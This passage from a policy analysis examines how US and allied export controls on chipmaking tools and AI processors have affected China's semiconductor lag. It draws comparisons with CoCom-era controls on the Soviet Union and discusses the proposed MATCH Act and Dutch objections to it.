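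U.S. refusals to license exports achieved little because the allies did not share the U.S. concern. Under the Wassenaar Arrangement, which the United States and 32 other countries set up in 1996, members exchange some information about sensitive exports, but each decides alone what to license. GAO found that no other member considered China's purchases of chipmaking equipment a threat. In May 1998 the Commerce Department stopped Emcore, a New Jersey company, from selling a deposition machine to a Chinese research institute, and the German company Aixtron then sold the institute an equivalent one.

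Delays in licensing, like refusals, could send a buyer to a supplier outside America. In 2001 SMIC tired of waiting for an American licence for a mask-making machine from ETEC, a Californian company, and bought one from Micronic of Sweden. The Commerce Department later let ETEC sell SMIC a more advanced model.

#### The two-generations practice

In March 2001 the Commerce official in charge of export controls told GAO that licensing officers tried to keep China at least two generations behind the commercial state of the art. A senior Defense official said the same. No regulation mentioned such a target. The Commerce, Defense and State departments replied that this was not their policy and that they judged each application individually under the published rules. However, in its detailed comments, Commerce acknowledged that it limited certain exports to equipment two generations old. GAO kept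 its finding but called the approach a practice instead of a policy.

GAO objected that nobody had done the analysis needed to choose the right distance, and it took no position on whether two generations was correct. The government had not studied the combined effect of exports on national security, and had not completed a study of foreign availability for chipmaking equipment since 1987. Such a study determines whether a buyer can get an item of comparable quality, in sufficient quantity, from outside the United States. Industry representatives told GAO that a new study would find foreign sources for every machine a chip factory needed. The representatives wanted looser controls, but the sales by Aixtron and Micronic support their claim.

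The US government did not publicly give up the idea of staying a fixed distance ahead until September 2022, when Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, said that a lead of a couple of generations was no longer enough and that the United States should keep "as large of a lead as possible".

### How the gap widened again

Six years after GAO's first report, its *Export Controls* (2008) found China still one generation behind. It put SMIC's 65-nanometre process one to two years behind the 45-nanometre processes of American companies. SMIC had kept pace with the industry for six years, but with a great deal of foreign help. About 97 per cent of what Chinese chipmakers spent on equipment in 2006 went to foreign suppliers, and no Chinese company made suitable lithography machines. In December 2007 IBM licensed its 45-nanometre process to SMIC.

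Very little of China's production was this advanced. In 2006 an industry association estimated that 82 per cent of China's capacity was for chips four to seven generations old and about 7 per cent was for chips within one generation of the best. The American government trusted SMIC enough that in October 2007 the Commerce Department made it one of the first companies in China that could receive certain controlled equipment without individual licences.

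The gap then grew for a decade, as the dates of comparable processes show:

| Process | TSMC's volume production | SMIC's production | Same-node lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 nm | 2006 | 2008 | about 2 years |
| 28 nm | 2011 | 2015 | about 4 years |
| 16 nm (TSMC), 14 nm (SMIC) | 2015 | late 2019 | over 4 years |
| 7 nm | 2018 | August 2023 | about 5 years |

The gap widened mostly before the United States restricted SMIC. This was partly because TSMC invested far more. In 2013 it invested almost $10 billion, while SMIC invested less than $1 billion. SMIC also lost a trade-secrets case against TSMC in 2009, and as a result paid $200 million, gave up a block of its shares and lost its founding chief executive. Chipmaking was getting harder too. SMIC had told GAO that it expected to start commercial production at 45 nanometres in 2009, but it did not sell such chips in volume until about 2012,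 even with a licence from IBM. It then had to learn to make FinFETs.

A rival can therefore fall behind even with access to most of the necessary machines. The recent controls do not account for all of today's lag, because SMIC was already more than four years behind when they began.

### The Soviet Union and CoCom

The Soviet Union faced much stricter controls. From the early 1950s the United States, its NATO allies (except Iceland) and Japan coordinated their exports to communist countries through a committee called CoCom. Members kept a common list of goods they would not sell, and any exception needed unanimous approval, so the American government could block a German sale. Wassenaar, which replaced CoCom, gives no member a veto over another's exports. But CoCom was based on an informal agreement, and some members interpreted the list loosely.

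In 1962 the Soviet government decided to build a centre for microelectronics at Zelenograd, near Moscow, and by 1976 the organisation based there employed almost 80,000 people in several cities. Malashevich and Malashevich, in *The Zelenograd Center of Microelectronics*, judge its first products equal to the world's best and say the Soviet lag began later. One of the two works for a Zelenograd chipmaker, so they may be generous. They write that CoCom's embargo covered measuring instruments, materials and precision machines as well as chips, so Soviet industry had to develop all of them itself. Soviet intelligence services obtained some foreign samples, but engineers could not copy them exactly because their own materials and machines were different.

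#### The Bucy report

By the 1970s the Pentagon worried that the controls covered the wrong things. It asked a panel led by Fred Bucy, an executive at the American chipmaker Texas Instruments, to study four industries, including semiconductors. Gordon Moore of Intel was among the semiconductor experts. The panel's report, the Defense Science Board's *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976), is usually called the Bucy Report.

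The panel's main conclusion was that the government should above all control knowledge of how to design and manufacture things. A country that learns to make a product, rather than just buying it, can go on to improve it, and nobody can take the knowledge back. The panel ranked 17 ways of transferring technology by how actively the seller teaches the buyer. Complete factories, joint ventures and licences with training came at the top, and trade exhibits at the bottom. The panel thought taking finished products apart rarely revealed how to make them. Among machines, it was most concerned about "keystone" equipment, the one specialised tool that completes an otherwise ordinary production line.

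It also distinguished between two kinds of lead. When both countries are improving the same technology step by step, the gap narrows regardless of export controls, because the follower benefits from its own work and from knowledge that spreads. Secrecy and export controls can protect a revolutionary advance for longer, because few people know how it works. The panel called lead time "extremely perishable" and wanted the strictest controls on revolutionary advances.

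Its members came largely from companies that wanted to sell more products abroad, and they recommended freeing most product sales from controls. Even so, China's later experience with joint ventures, foreign-owned factories and IBM's licence supports their ranking, which put such transfers near the top.

#### How far behind, and why

American estimates of the Soviet lag varied with the technology. A 1983 intelligence estimate, quoted in CIA's *Declassification Review of NIE 11-12-83, Volumes I and II*, put the technology available for future Soviet weapons about five years behind the West, but some areas of computing as much as 15 years behind. CIA's *The USSR Confronts the Information Revolution* reported that Western experts generally thought Soviet information technology was five to ten years behind or more. A National Academy of Sciences committee estimated that the West led by five to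 ten years in technology generally, according to the Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds*.

Officials disagreed about whether the lead over the Soviets was shrinking. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985) warned that the Soviets had narrowed it in nearly all key areas, particularly microelectronics. They had obtained more than 2,500 pieces of Western equipment for making microelectronics since the early 1970s, and reserved about half a billion roubles a year for Western hardware and documents. Copying an American machine for testing memory chips saved them several hundred person-years of work. But the CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) predicted that the Soviets would fall further behind in computers throughout the 1980s.

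Both could be right, because stolen machines and designs could help Soviet engineers match a particular chip while the country remained bad at producing reliable computers in large numbers. The Pentagon was also arguing for tighter controls, which gave it a reason to stress Soviet successes. But even the Pentagon thought Soviet designers would have to keep following Western innovation, because they worked with weak incentives, rigid bureaucracies and too much secrecy.

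Most accounts give these internal problems at least as much weight as the embargo. The CIA analysts wrote that factory managers had to meet production quotas, often at the expense of quality, and gained little by taking risks. Design institutes were separate from factories, which sometimes had to redesign a product before they could make it. The historian Chris Miller, interviewed for Freethink's *Why the USSR and China fell behind the US in the Chip Cold War*, points to American chipmakers' vast civilian market. Soviet chipmakers had nothing comparable, so they lacked the orders that pay for new factories and provide practice at making chips.

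Gustafson (1981), in *Selling the Russians the Rope?*, went furthest, arguing that obstacles inside the Soviet system had far greater effects than even the strictest Western embargo could. Soviet industry could buy a modern machine without learning to improve on it or spread its use to other factories. The exceptions were mainly military fields in which the Soviets were already skilled, and Gustafson supported controls in those fields. He also thought controls worked best where the United States was clearly ahead of other Western countries. In 1979 American high-technology exports to the Soviet Union were $183 million, about a tenth of what West Germany, France and Japan sold it in advanced machinery.

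No one can separate the effects of the embargo from those of the economic system, because the Soviet Union had both throughout. China's recovery doesn't separate them either, because CoCom was dissolved in 1994, just as China was opening its chip industry to foreign investors. The industry's access to technology and the economy around it therefore improved together.

### What carries over to the present

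Neither precedent is a reliable guide to how long the current lead will last. The Soviet lag lasted for decades, but China today has few of the weaknesses that helped prolong it. China's rapid catch-up in the 1990s depended on machines and partners it can no longer get at the leading edge.

EUV is the biggest change since the GAO reports. In 1998 a Chinese buyer refused by Emcore could go to Aixtron, but a buyer refused EUV machines by ASML has no other supplier. EUV also fits the Bucy panel's descriptions of a keystone machine and a revolutionary advance, the kind of lead the panel thought controls could protect longest. SMIC's work with DUV is closer to the step-by-step progress the panel expected to continue despite controls, and SMIC did reach 7 nanometres that way. It has still fallen further behind TSMC, because TSMC moved on to EUV.

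Other tools are more like those of 2002, with suppliers in several countries, now including China. Chinese chipmakers bought about 3 per cent of their equipment from domestic companies in 2006 and 35 per cent in 2025, so a study of foreign availability today would have to count Chinese machines as well as Japanese and European ones. That makes a long-lasting lead over China in etching and deposition less likely than one over the Soviet Union was.

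China is also far better than the Soviet Union was at using the foreign technology it gets. It has a huge civilian market, its companies compete for customers, and many of its engineers have worked or studied abroad. It bought its foreign machines openly and in bulk, along with the service and training needed to use them productively, while Soviet agents had to smuggle many of theirs. If Gustafson was right that the Soviet Union stayed behind mainly because of its own institutions, keeping China behind depends much more on export controls.

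The military value of a lead has changed too. In 2002 the processor in the F-22, America's newest fighter aircraft, had features of 0.8 microns, at least four generations older than what China could make. GAO noted that better chips did not mean China could build better weapons, because its defence industry struggled to make complex systems work together. A country training large AI models needs many modern processors, so a lead in manufacturing can limit it directly. Because it needs so many, the share of Chinese capacity near the leading edge, which was 7 per cent in 2006, would matter as much as the one-generation gap.

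## What have the controls done to the gap so far?

The effect of the export controls is the difference between today's gap and the gap there would be without them, and nobody can observe that second gap. Comparing China before and after the controls is a poor substitute because, before 2019, SMIC was already falling behind TSMC and the Chinese government was already trying to replace foreign technology.

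A 2006 Chinese government plan called for self-sufficiency in semiconductors, and a 2015 roadmap for the industrial programme Made in China 2025 added deadlines. Chinese suppliers were to provide half the tools for 90- to 32-nanometre processes by 2020, an immersion DUV machine by 2025 and an EUV machine by 2030. Gregory Allen recounts this history in CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, which has data up to 2024. Both plans came before the modern export controls, which he dates from April 2018, when the US government stopped American companies from selling chips to ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications company.

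The controls also had some effect before they were imposed, because Chinese companies expected them and reacted early. In 2019, before any significant American control applied to the memory maker YMTC, the company and its suppliers put more than 800 people to work full time on removing American technology.

### The delay beyond 7 nanometres

SMIC has made 7-nanometre-class phone chips since August 2023 but still has no equivalent of TSMC's N5. McGuire (2025), in *Protecting the Foundation*, told a House subcommittee that the tool controls were the biggest single constraint on Chinese chipmaking and had widened the gap from two generations in 2019 to three. He had worked on export controls in the White House and the State Department, so he was partly judging his own work.

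The number of generations between SMIC and TSMC is weak evidence because it depends so much on the date chosen. In late 2019 SMIC was at 14 nanometres and TSMC at 7, a gap of two generations if 10 nanometres counts as one. The gap grew to three with TSMC's N5 process in 2020 and to four with N3 at the end of 2022. It fell to two when SMIC moved to 7 nanometres in August 2023, then returned to three with TSMC's N2 at the end of 2025. By this count the gap was three generations both in October 2022, when the broad controls began, and at the end of 2025.

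A better test is to project SMIC's earlier record forward. Its lag was about two years for the process TSMC introduced in 2006 and about four and a half for the one TSMC introduced in 2015. Without controls, the lag might have stayed at four and a half years, or it might have kept growing by a little over three months a year.

| TSMC process | SMIC's equivalent if the lag had stayed the same | If the lag had kept growing | What happened |
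|---|---|---|---|
| N7 (2018) | late 2022 | mid-2023 | August 2023 |
| N5 (2020) | late 2024 | early 2026 | none yet; perhaps 2028–2029 |

SMIC reached 7 nanometres about when we would expect from its record, and fell behind schedule only after that. This timing is consistent with the ban on EUV machines being the cause, because TSMC made its first 7-nanometre chips with DUV but needed EUV for N5. On these assumptions, the controls will delay SMIC's N5 equivalent by two to five years, of which one or two have already passed. The estimate is rough because it attributes to the controls everything that went wrong at SMIC after 2019, and Intel's trouble with its 10-nanometre process shows that a chipmaker can lose years without any controls.

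AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) describes a much larger effect. In its scenario without the controls, SMIC would have received its first EUV machine in 2019 and probably bought many more with state money. It would now be second only to TSMC in advanced AI chips, and Western companies would have invested less because they expected lower profits. That is possible but generous to SMIC. Samsung and Intel had EUV machines and more experience, and neither has become a close second to TSMC.

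### The shortage of AI chips

China will make 1 to 2 per cent as many AI chips as American companies in 2026, according to *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls* by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank that considers the tool controls highly effective. In a June 2026 text published by the Hudson Institute, Feith cites similar estimates by another think tank, the Institute for Progress. They put American output at the equivalent of 6.89 million Nvidia B300 processors and Huawei's at 62,000 to 160,000, or 0.9 to 2.3 per cent of American output.

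These figures are compatible with those of Epoch AI, which puts Huawei at just under 4 per cent of Nvidia's computing power, or 0.5 per cent counting only processors with Chinese memory. The two groups' figures probably differ mostly because they treat foreign parts differently.

A small share of output does not by itself show that the controls worked, since Nvidia would have had a large lead anyway. Two forecasts of chip performance have the same problem, because they depend on Nvidia's plans as much as on Huawei's difficulties. McGuire expected Huawei's best chip to fall from 20 per cent of the performance of the best American one to 4 per cent by the end of 2027. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, where McGuire works, also starts from a fivefold gap but forecasts a 17-fold gap by 2027, which would put Huawei's best chip at about 6 per cent.

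Huawei's history is better evidence. TSMC made Huawei's first Ascend 910 in 2019. After the American rules of 2020 cut it off from TSMC, Huawei moved production to mainland China, and by 2022 it was making the 910B, only a slight improvement on the 910. Without TSMC, Huawei therefore lost most of three years in which it might have brought out a new generation.

### Have the controls helped Chinese toolmakers?

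A ban on foreign machines also gives Chinese toolmakers customers. In Reuters' *China reportedly mandates 50% domestic equipment rule for chipmakers* (2025), a former employee of the toolmaker Naura says, "Before, domestic fabs like SMIC would prefer U.S. equipment". The former employee says the factories had no choice but to work with Chinese suppliers once the 2023 restrictions took effect.

Chinese toolmakers have gained market share since then, though not everywhere. Yole Group's *China’s semiconductor equipment localization enters a new growth phase* estimates their share of the Chinese market. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) used sales data to calculate their share of the world market for each type of machine.

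| Share held by Chinese toolmakers | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| All tools bought in China | 8% (2021) | 23.2% (2025) |
| Wafer polishing, worldwide | 1.5% (2022) | almost 11% (2023) |
| Etching and cleaning, worldwide | under 3% (2019) | almost 9% (2024) |
| Deposition, worldwide | 2% (2019) | 7% (2024) |
| Lithography, worldwide | negligible (2019) | negligible (2024) |

The jump in polishing machines is the clearest sign that the controls increased demand, because it came in the year after the October 2022 rules. CSET thinks the controls almost certainly contributed to the gains in general. But its market-share figures include sales of machines for old processes. Chinese companies still had less than 1 per cent of the market in atomic layer deposition, which matters most for advanced chips.

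Yole's figure for 2025 is well below the Chinese industry association's 35 per cent. China spent $49.3 billion on chipmaking tools that year, so Chinese toolmakers' domestic sales would be about $11 billion using Yole's share or $17 billion using the association's. The association's figure rose by ten percentage points in a year, as van Gerven (2026) noted in *China’s chip industry uses 35 percent domestically sourced equipment*. Toolmakers' own claims deserve more caution. Noon (2024), in *How Washington Can Save its Semiconductor Controls on China*, cited the head of a major Chinese toolmaker as saying that domestic machines could replace 80 per cent of imports by the end of 2024. The association put the domestic share that year at 25 per cent.

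#### Sales and orders

In the first half of 2025, Naura's revenue rose by 30 per cent to 16 billion yuan, and its rival AMEC's rose by 44 per cent to 5 billion. Hsiao (2026) reports in *China's chip-tool makers are winning share and paying for it in margins* that nine of ten listed Chinese toolmakers were still growing a year later, by 13.9 to 49.1 per cent. The two largest increases in profit came mostly from items unrelated to selling machines.

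Naura then almost stopped growing. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was only 1.3 per cent higher than a year before, according to 张甜甜 of the Chinese business news service Yicai. SEMI (2026), the industry's trade association, reported that world sales of chipmaking equipment grew by 45 per cent in the same quarter. Naura said it was short of some parts and had given large customers discounts to win market share.

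One quarter's sales may be misleading, because a toolmaker can book a sale only after the customer has tested the machine, which takes 3 to 24 months. AMEC had more than 18 billion yuan of unfilled orders. Li (2026), in *China's chip equipment makers ride record AI orders into 2027*, reported record orders and warned that late components could delay deliveries. Chinese toolmakers currently seem limited more by what they can build than by demand.

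#### State money and guaranteed customers

China's main chip investment fund, the "Big Fund", raised 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. The second round was 47 per cent larger than the first, and the third was 69 per cent larger than the second. The increase was therefore bigger after the broad controls, but the rounds were already growing well before them. Total public funding since 2014 is about $150 billion, according to CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*.

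The government also provides customers. It has never published its rule that half the equipment for new capacity must be Chinese, but three people told Reuters that officials usually reject applications that fall short. They make exceptions for advanced production lines, where Chinese machines are not yet good enough. The rule makes chipmakers choose Chinese suppliers even for machines they could legally import, so some of the recent gains come from Beijing's policy more directly than from Washington's.

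State-affiliated organisations placed a record 421 orders for Chinese lithography machines and parts in 2025, but the orders were worth only 850 million yuan, an average of about 2 million yuan ($290,000) each. An advanced immersion machine from ASML costs about 300 times as much, so most of the orders must have been for parts or simple equipment.

### Would China have done this anyway?

ITIF's *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* argues that the ban on AI chips does the United States more harm than good. Chinese companies that can't buy from Nvidia have to buy from Huawei, and their orders pay for Huawei's next chip. Nvidia loses money it could have spent on research. In 2025 it reported a $5.5 billion loss from the restrictions on the H20. ITIF also quotes Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who said that China was "right behind us", though he has a commercial interest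 in selling there.

ITIF makes an exception to this argument for the restrictions on EUV and other advanced machines, which it supports because machines are easier to control than the chips they make. CSIS's *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* does apply the argument to tools. It argues that the American controls have greatly sped up China's effort to do without American machines, because Chinese chipmakers no longer trust American suppliers to deliver.

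In reply, Allen argues that China had wanted to replace foreign tools all along and that the controls have no simple relationship with its progress. China came to dominate solar cells and the machines that make them without any American export controls. Tesla helped build up a Chinese supply chain for electric cars that now serves its competitors. In chipmaking, Allen cites a Bernstein Research analysis that found a product's difficulty predicted China's progress better than the strength of the controls did.

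Allen also compared research spending at eight listed Chinese toolmakers. Spending grew very fast both before and after the controls began, but somewhat more slowly after 2021. Allen suggests that the early controls made China want its own tools but still let foreign experts and suppliers help, whereas the rules of 2022 and 2023 cut off much of that help. Stockpiling of foreign machines may also have temporarily reduced orders for Chinese ones. Allen considers both explanations plausible and says the data are not enough to settle the matter. The data also leave out Huawei's toolmaking subsidiaries.

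The reply answers the claim that China would have stayed dependent if Washington had kept allowing sales. China set its target of an EUV machine by 2030, for instance, four years before the ban on selling it one. The reply is weaker against the claim that the controls sped China up. Allen accepts that they increased the desire for Chinese tools, and his data end before the industry association recorded the jump from 25 to 35 per cent. Neither side can separate the effect of the controls from that of the subsidies.

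Company results don't show what the controls have done to the gap either. *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, presents strong sales by Chinese chipmakers as evidence that the controls are speeding up self-sufficiency. Its most striking example is the memory maker CXMT, whose revenue rose 613 per cent in a year, but CXMT's chief executive attributed the rise to new capacity and higher prices during a shortage of memory chips.

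### How much the controls let through

The controls were weaker in practice than what the US government announced, because a great deal of restricted technology, or technology nearly as good, still reached China.

#### Machines, parts and servicing

In 2024 Chinese companies bought $38 billion of equipment from the five largest foreign toolmakers, 66 per cent more than in 2022, according to *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025) by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank that wants tighter controls. ARY News' *US lawmakers call for broader ban on chipmaking tool sales to China* reported that a House committee found these purchases broke no law.

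The rise was steepest for immersion DUV machines. ASML sold China 15 to 20 a year in 2021 and 2022 and about 90 in 2024, McGuire said. The Netherlands did not extend its controls on these machines until September 2024, which gave Chinese companies about two years to stock up, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026).

AEI estimates that the 90 machines could support several million 7-nanometre-class wafers a year. Each could in theory make 2.4 million exposures a year, so at 40 exposures per wafer they could support about 450,000 wafers a month. China actually makes 20,000 to 60,000 a month, at most 13 per cent of that. The calculation assumes that the machines never stop and make only advanced chips, but many went to factories for older chips. In July 2024 ASML's chief executive said that Chinese customers were struggling to absorb what they had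 bought, and Allen concluded that many machines were probably still waiting to be installed. The stockpile lets China keep adding capacity for years.

Five chipmakers under American restrictions were among the 30 biggest customers of every major toolmaker between 2022 and 2024, according to a finding by the House Select Committee on the CCP that McGuire cited. Over the same period, ASML and Tokyo Electron more than tripled their revenue from Chinese companies that American firms could not supply. The US government also made exceptions by licensing equipment for SMIC, according to the committee's *Selling the Forges of the Future*.

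Servicing and parts may matter as much as new machines. American companies have stopped maintaining equipment at advanced Chinese factories, but ASML and other allied companies still do, which helps the factories upgrade machines as well as keep them running. CNAS cited an expert who said ASML's machines need maintenance from the company about every six months, and CNAS expected China's immersion machines to deteriorate significantly within a year without it. Japanese and other allied suppliers can also still sell most components to Chinese toolmakers. Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation told the same House hearing as McGuire that the controls had missed "the machines that make the machines", according to Medill on the Hill's *House committee warns export control loopholes are accelerating China's chipmaking* (2025).

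#### Processors

The largest known leak of chips is the Ascend dies that TSMC made and Huawei obtained. That one enforcement failure gave Huawei almost a year's output at the 2025 rate. AEI says most of Huawei's 2025 processors used TSMC dies, which helps explain why the US Commerce Department told Congress that year to expect only 200,000 processors, a quarter of what Huawei made.

Nobody has a reliable total for smuggled Nvidia processors. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* mentions one criminal case in Singapore involving $390 million of servers. Suri (2026), in *The US’ Unprecedented Threat to Foreign Semiconductor Firms*, puts the trade in smuggled servers in the billions of dollars. The US government has few people abroad to stop it. Kevin Wolf, a former head of export administration at the Commerce Department, testified that only two American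 officers deal specifically with export controls on China (The Star, *‘Close the loopholes’*, 2025).

China could also get many chips legally. It reportedly imported about a million of Nvidia's slowed-down processors in 2024, more than Huawei made in 2025.

### Western toolmakers' revenue and research

CSIS's paper on the limits of chip controls says toolmakers lost substantial revenue in China and therefore have less to spend on research, but the toolmakers' accounts up to 2024 don't support this. Allen found that the three largest American toolmakers' sales grew faster in China than elsewhere every year from 2016 to 2024, though the 2024 figure was an estimate. The same was broadly true of ASML and the two leading Japanese companies. In 2024 China provided nearly 39 per cent of the combined revenue of the five largest toolmakers, according to PYMNTS, a business news site.

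They might have sold even more without the controls, including EUV machines. But ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, told investors in 2024 that the company plans around world demand for wafers, regardless of which country makes them. ASML still sells the machines if a factory is built in Taiwan or Arizona instead of Shanghai.

Because Chinese companies were buying early, sales to China should fall as they use up their stocks. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chip tool makers posted record 2025 revenues while margins slipped* reports that Tokyo Electron expected China's share of its revenue to fall from over 40 per cent to about 35 per cent the following year. So far the AI boom has more than made up for any losses. *应用材料 FY2026Q3 营收达 91.15 亿美元，创公司历史最高环比增长* (Yang, 2026) reports that Applied Materials took in a record $9.1 billion in the quarter that ended in July 2026, 25 per cent more than a year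 earlier. There is therefore little sign of a squeeze on research, though a slump in AI spending would make the loss of Chinese customers much more damaging.

The United States has lost some manufacturing. Allen found that the three American toolmakers' sales to China were 1.6 times US exports of chipmaking equipment to China in 2021 and 3.1 times in 2024, because the companies increasingly shipped from factories abroad. Industry sources told CSIS that the early controls had encouraged this, since they mostly covered goods shipped from the United States.

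### Judging the tool controls

The controls on tools have probably slowed China, mainly by denying it EUV machines, since SMIC's delay begins at the point where TSMC started to depend on them. The controls on other tools have achieved less. Chinese companies bought tens of billions of dollars of equipment as the rules tightened, and in etching, deposition and polishing the controls have probably helped Chinese suppliers and hurt foreign ones. The Chinese suppliers' gains have not yet given SMIC a process comparable to N5.

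SMIC's next process would be the most useful new evidence. If SMIC sells an N5 equivalent in volume in 2027, the estimated delay falls from two to five years to between one and three. If it has none by 2030, the delay is at least four years. Better data on Chinese purchases would help test the substitution argument. If Chinese toolmakers gained as much in machines that the United States never restricted as in similar machines that it did restrict, subsidies and the 50 per cent rule would be a likelier cause than the controls.

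A Chinese EUV machine in volume production before about 2033 would count against the controls only if the ban had led China to develop it sooner. The 2015 target suggests that China would have tried to build one anyway, but budgets and staffing from before 2019 would show how serious that effort was.

### Judging the chip controls

The effect of the chip controls is harder to establish. Cutting Huawei off from TSMC clearly set back its processors, even though some of TSMC's dies reached it later. Limits on Nvidia's sales left China with weaker chips, but stockpiles, legal sales and smuggling reduced the effect. In July 2025 AI Frontiers concluded that the chip controls had not seriously slowed the improvement of Chinese AI models, though they may have made it harder to serve large numbers of users. DeepSeek, for example, had restricted access to its R1 model, presumably because it lacked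 computing power. But media reports suggested that up to 80 per cent of China's AI chips might be idle, which would suggest bad management as well as a shortage.

ITIF's argument is more persuasive for chips than for tools, because Huawei already has a product that Chinese customers can buy instead of Nvidia's. However, Huawei can't quickly make more processors to fill extra orders while it is short of high-bandwidth memory and SMIC is short of spare capacity. The tool controls therefore limit how much Huawei gains from the chip controls. If Chinese memory and wafer production grew several-fold, that limit would disappear, and each Nvidia chip the United States withheld would be more likely to lead to a sale for Huawei.

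The January 2026 rule on Nvidia's H200 provides a test of ITIF's claim that the ban had been helping Huawei. IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* estimates that the rule allows sales equivalent to 900,000 H200s, or about two years of Chinese production. The production range it cites, 227,400 to 606,400 a year, implies one and a half to four years. If large H200 sales led to a clear fall in Huawei's orders or investment, ITIF would be right. Sales have been too small so far to tell.

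Beijing's behaviour suggests that the effect would be limited. In November 2025, after Washington had let H20 sales resume, Reuters reported that Beijing had ordered new state-funded data centres to use Chinese chips, according to *China's AI Chip Industry Takes Root*. Huawei would keep those customers whatever Nvidia was allowed to sell.

A reliable count of smuggled processors could also change the judgement. CNAS (2026) points out that AI chips need replacing every few years, so a single large shipment does not free China from the controls. But a steady flow of several hundred thousand a year would be comparable to Huawei's own output, and the ban would then raise the price China pays for foreign chips more than it reduced the number China gets.

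## Does the United States control the lead it relies on?

The United States controls only part of the lead. TSMC is Taiwanese, ASML is Dutch and Tokyo Electron is Japanese, and CSIS (2025) also counts Germany and South Korea among the countries that control chokepoints. The American government can still restrict what these companies sell because they all use American technology. It can do so only while they need that technology and their governments tolerate the restrictions.

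### How American rules reach foreign factories

The legal basis is the foreign direct product rule, which dates from 1959. It has several versions for different goods and customers, but each combines a test of the product's origin with a test of its destination.

A product meets the origin test if it results directly from certain American technology or software. It also meets the test if it is made by a foreign plant, or a "major component" of one, that results from such technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defines a major component as equipment essential to production, including testing equipment. One American-designed inspection machine can therefore bring a fab's chips under the rule, even if every other machine is Dutch or Japanese.

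The destination test depends on what the seller knows. According to a Bureau of Industry and Security summary of the rule for one group of companies on the Entity List, a seller needs a licence if it knows the product will go into a part or machine that a listed company makes, buys or orders. It also needs one if a listed company is a party to the sale.

The version of the rule for chipmaking tools exempts countries on a list and those with equivalent controls, according to the law firm Blank Rome (2024). The list includes the Netherlands and Japan but not South Korea or Taiwan, so the decision on whether ASML may sell an immersion DUV machine to a Chinese chipmaker rests mainly with the Dutch government.

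The rule also does not cover products made without any American technology. ASML could not easily make such a product, because its subsidiary in San Diego builds the light sources for its machines. Makers of simpler tools might be able to, and each new restriction gives them more reason to try.

The United States also has limited power to enforce its controls. BIS's main threat against a foreign company is to cut it off from American technology. TSMC has to take that threat seriously because it could not run its fabs without American tools, but a Chinese toolmaker that BIS has already cut off has little left to lose. BIS would also find it hard to carry out the threat in full against ASML, because Intel and TSMC would then lose their only source of EUV machines.

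### What the MATCH Act would require

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, which a bipartisan group introduced in April 2026, would end the special treatment of the Netherlands and Japan unless they adopted equivalent controls. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* reports that the bill as introduced would have banned exports of DUV lithography machines to all of China, restricted five Chinese chip companies by name and given allies 150 days to follow.

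Michael Baumgartner, the Republican who sponsors the House bill, offered a more detailed text later that month. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) sets out this schedule:

| Time after the act becomes law | Step |
|---|---|
| Immediately | The US government starts talks with allies |
| 90 days | Agencies finish identifying the "chokepoint" tools and the Chinese factories to restrict |
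| 120 days | Agencies report to Congress on the talks |
| 240 days | Agencies certify that all allies have matching controls, or name those that don't |
| 300 days | Latest deadline, if the Commerce Department uses its one waiver |
| 5 years | The act expires |

Allies would have to stop exports of chokepoint tools to all of China, or adopt controls with the same practical effect. They would also have to refuse export licences by default for anything bound for the restricted factories, and require licences to service machines there.

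If an ally refused, the Commerce Department would have to impose American controls on its tools. It could claim jurisdiction over the tools directly or restrict the American components inside them, and any controlled American content above zero would be enough. The department could lift these controls once the ally adopted its own, but would have to restore them within 60 days of finding that the ally had weakened them. Companies that ignored the rules could face fines, seizure of assets or the loss of American technology, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*

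To decide which tools are chokepoints, agencies would need a way to tell whether China already makes a comparable tool in high volume. This resembles the study of foreign availability that GAO found missing in 2002. China could in principle free a tool from the controls by learning to make a comparable one in high volume. UBS expects China to produce immersion DUV machines in high volume between 2028 and 2031, within the act's five-year life, though they would also have to be comparable to ASML's.

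The purpose is partly commercial, because allied companies can still service machines in advanced Chinese factories, while American companies cannot. The substitute bars the Commerce Department from using its waiver in a way that would harm American companies' technological lead over allied companies. Matching controls would also prevent a repeat of 1998, when a German company sold the machine that an American company had been stopped from selling.

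### The Dutch objections

The Dutch government objects above all to Washington deciding what a Dutch company may export. The foreign ministry called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the foreign trade minister, told parliament in November that a US bill to curb ASML's sales to China went "far, far too far" and could stop the company from doing any business there (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales to China*). The European Union's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, also wants allies to agree on controls through consultation.

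The Dutch also dispute that the bill is needed. Prime Minister Rob Jetten said existing rules make it unnecessary, according to ABC News' *Dutch minister heads to Washington in last-ditch bid to halt ban* (2026). The finance minister, Eelco Heinen, says ASML's exports will not give China a technological advantage, according to a headline from the publisher of The Hague Insider's *Inside the Dutch lobby against the MATCH Act* (2026). Heinen is right that China would still be behind, but SMIC uses DUV machines to make its 7-nanometre-class chips, and no Chinese machine has yet proved able to replace ASML's for the finest layers.

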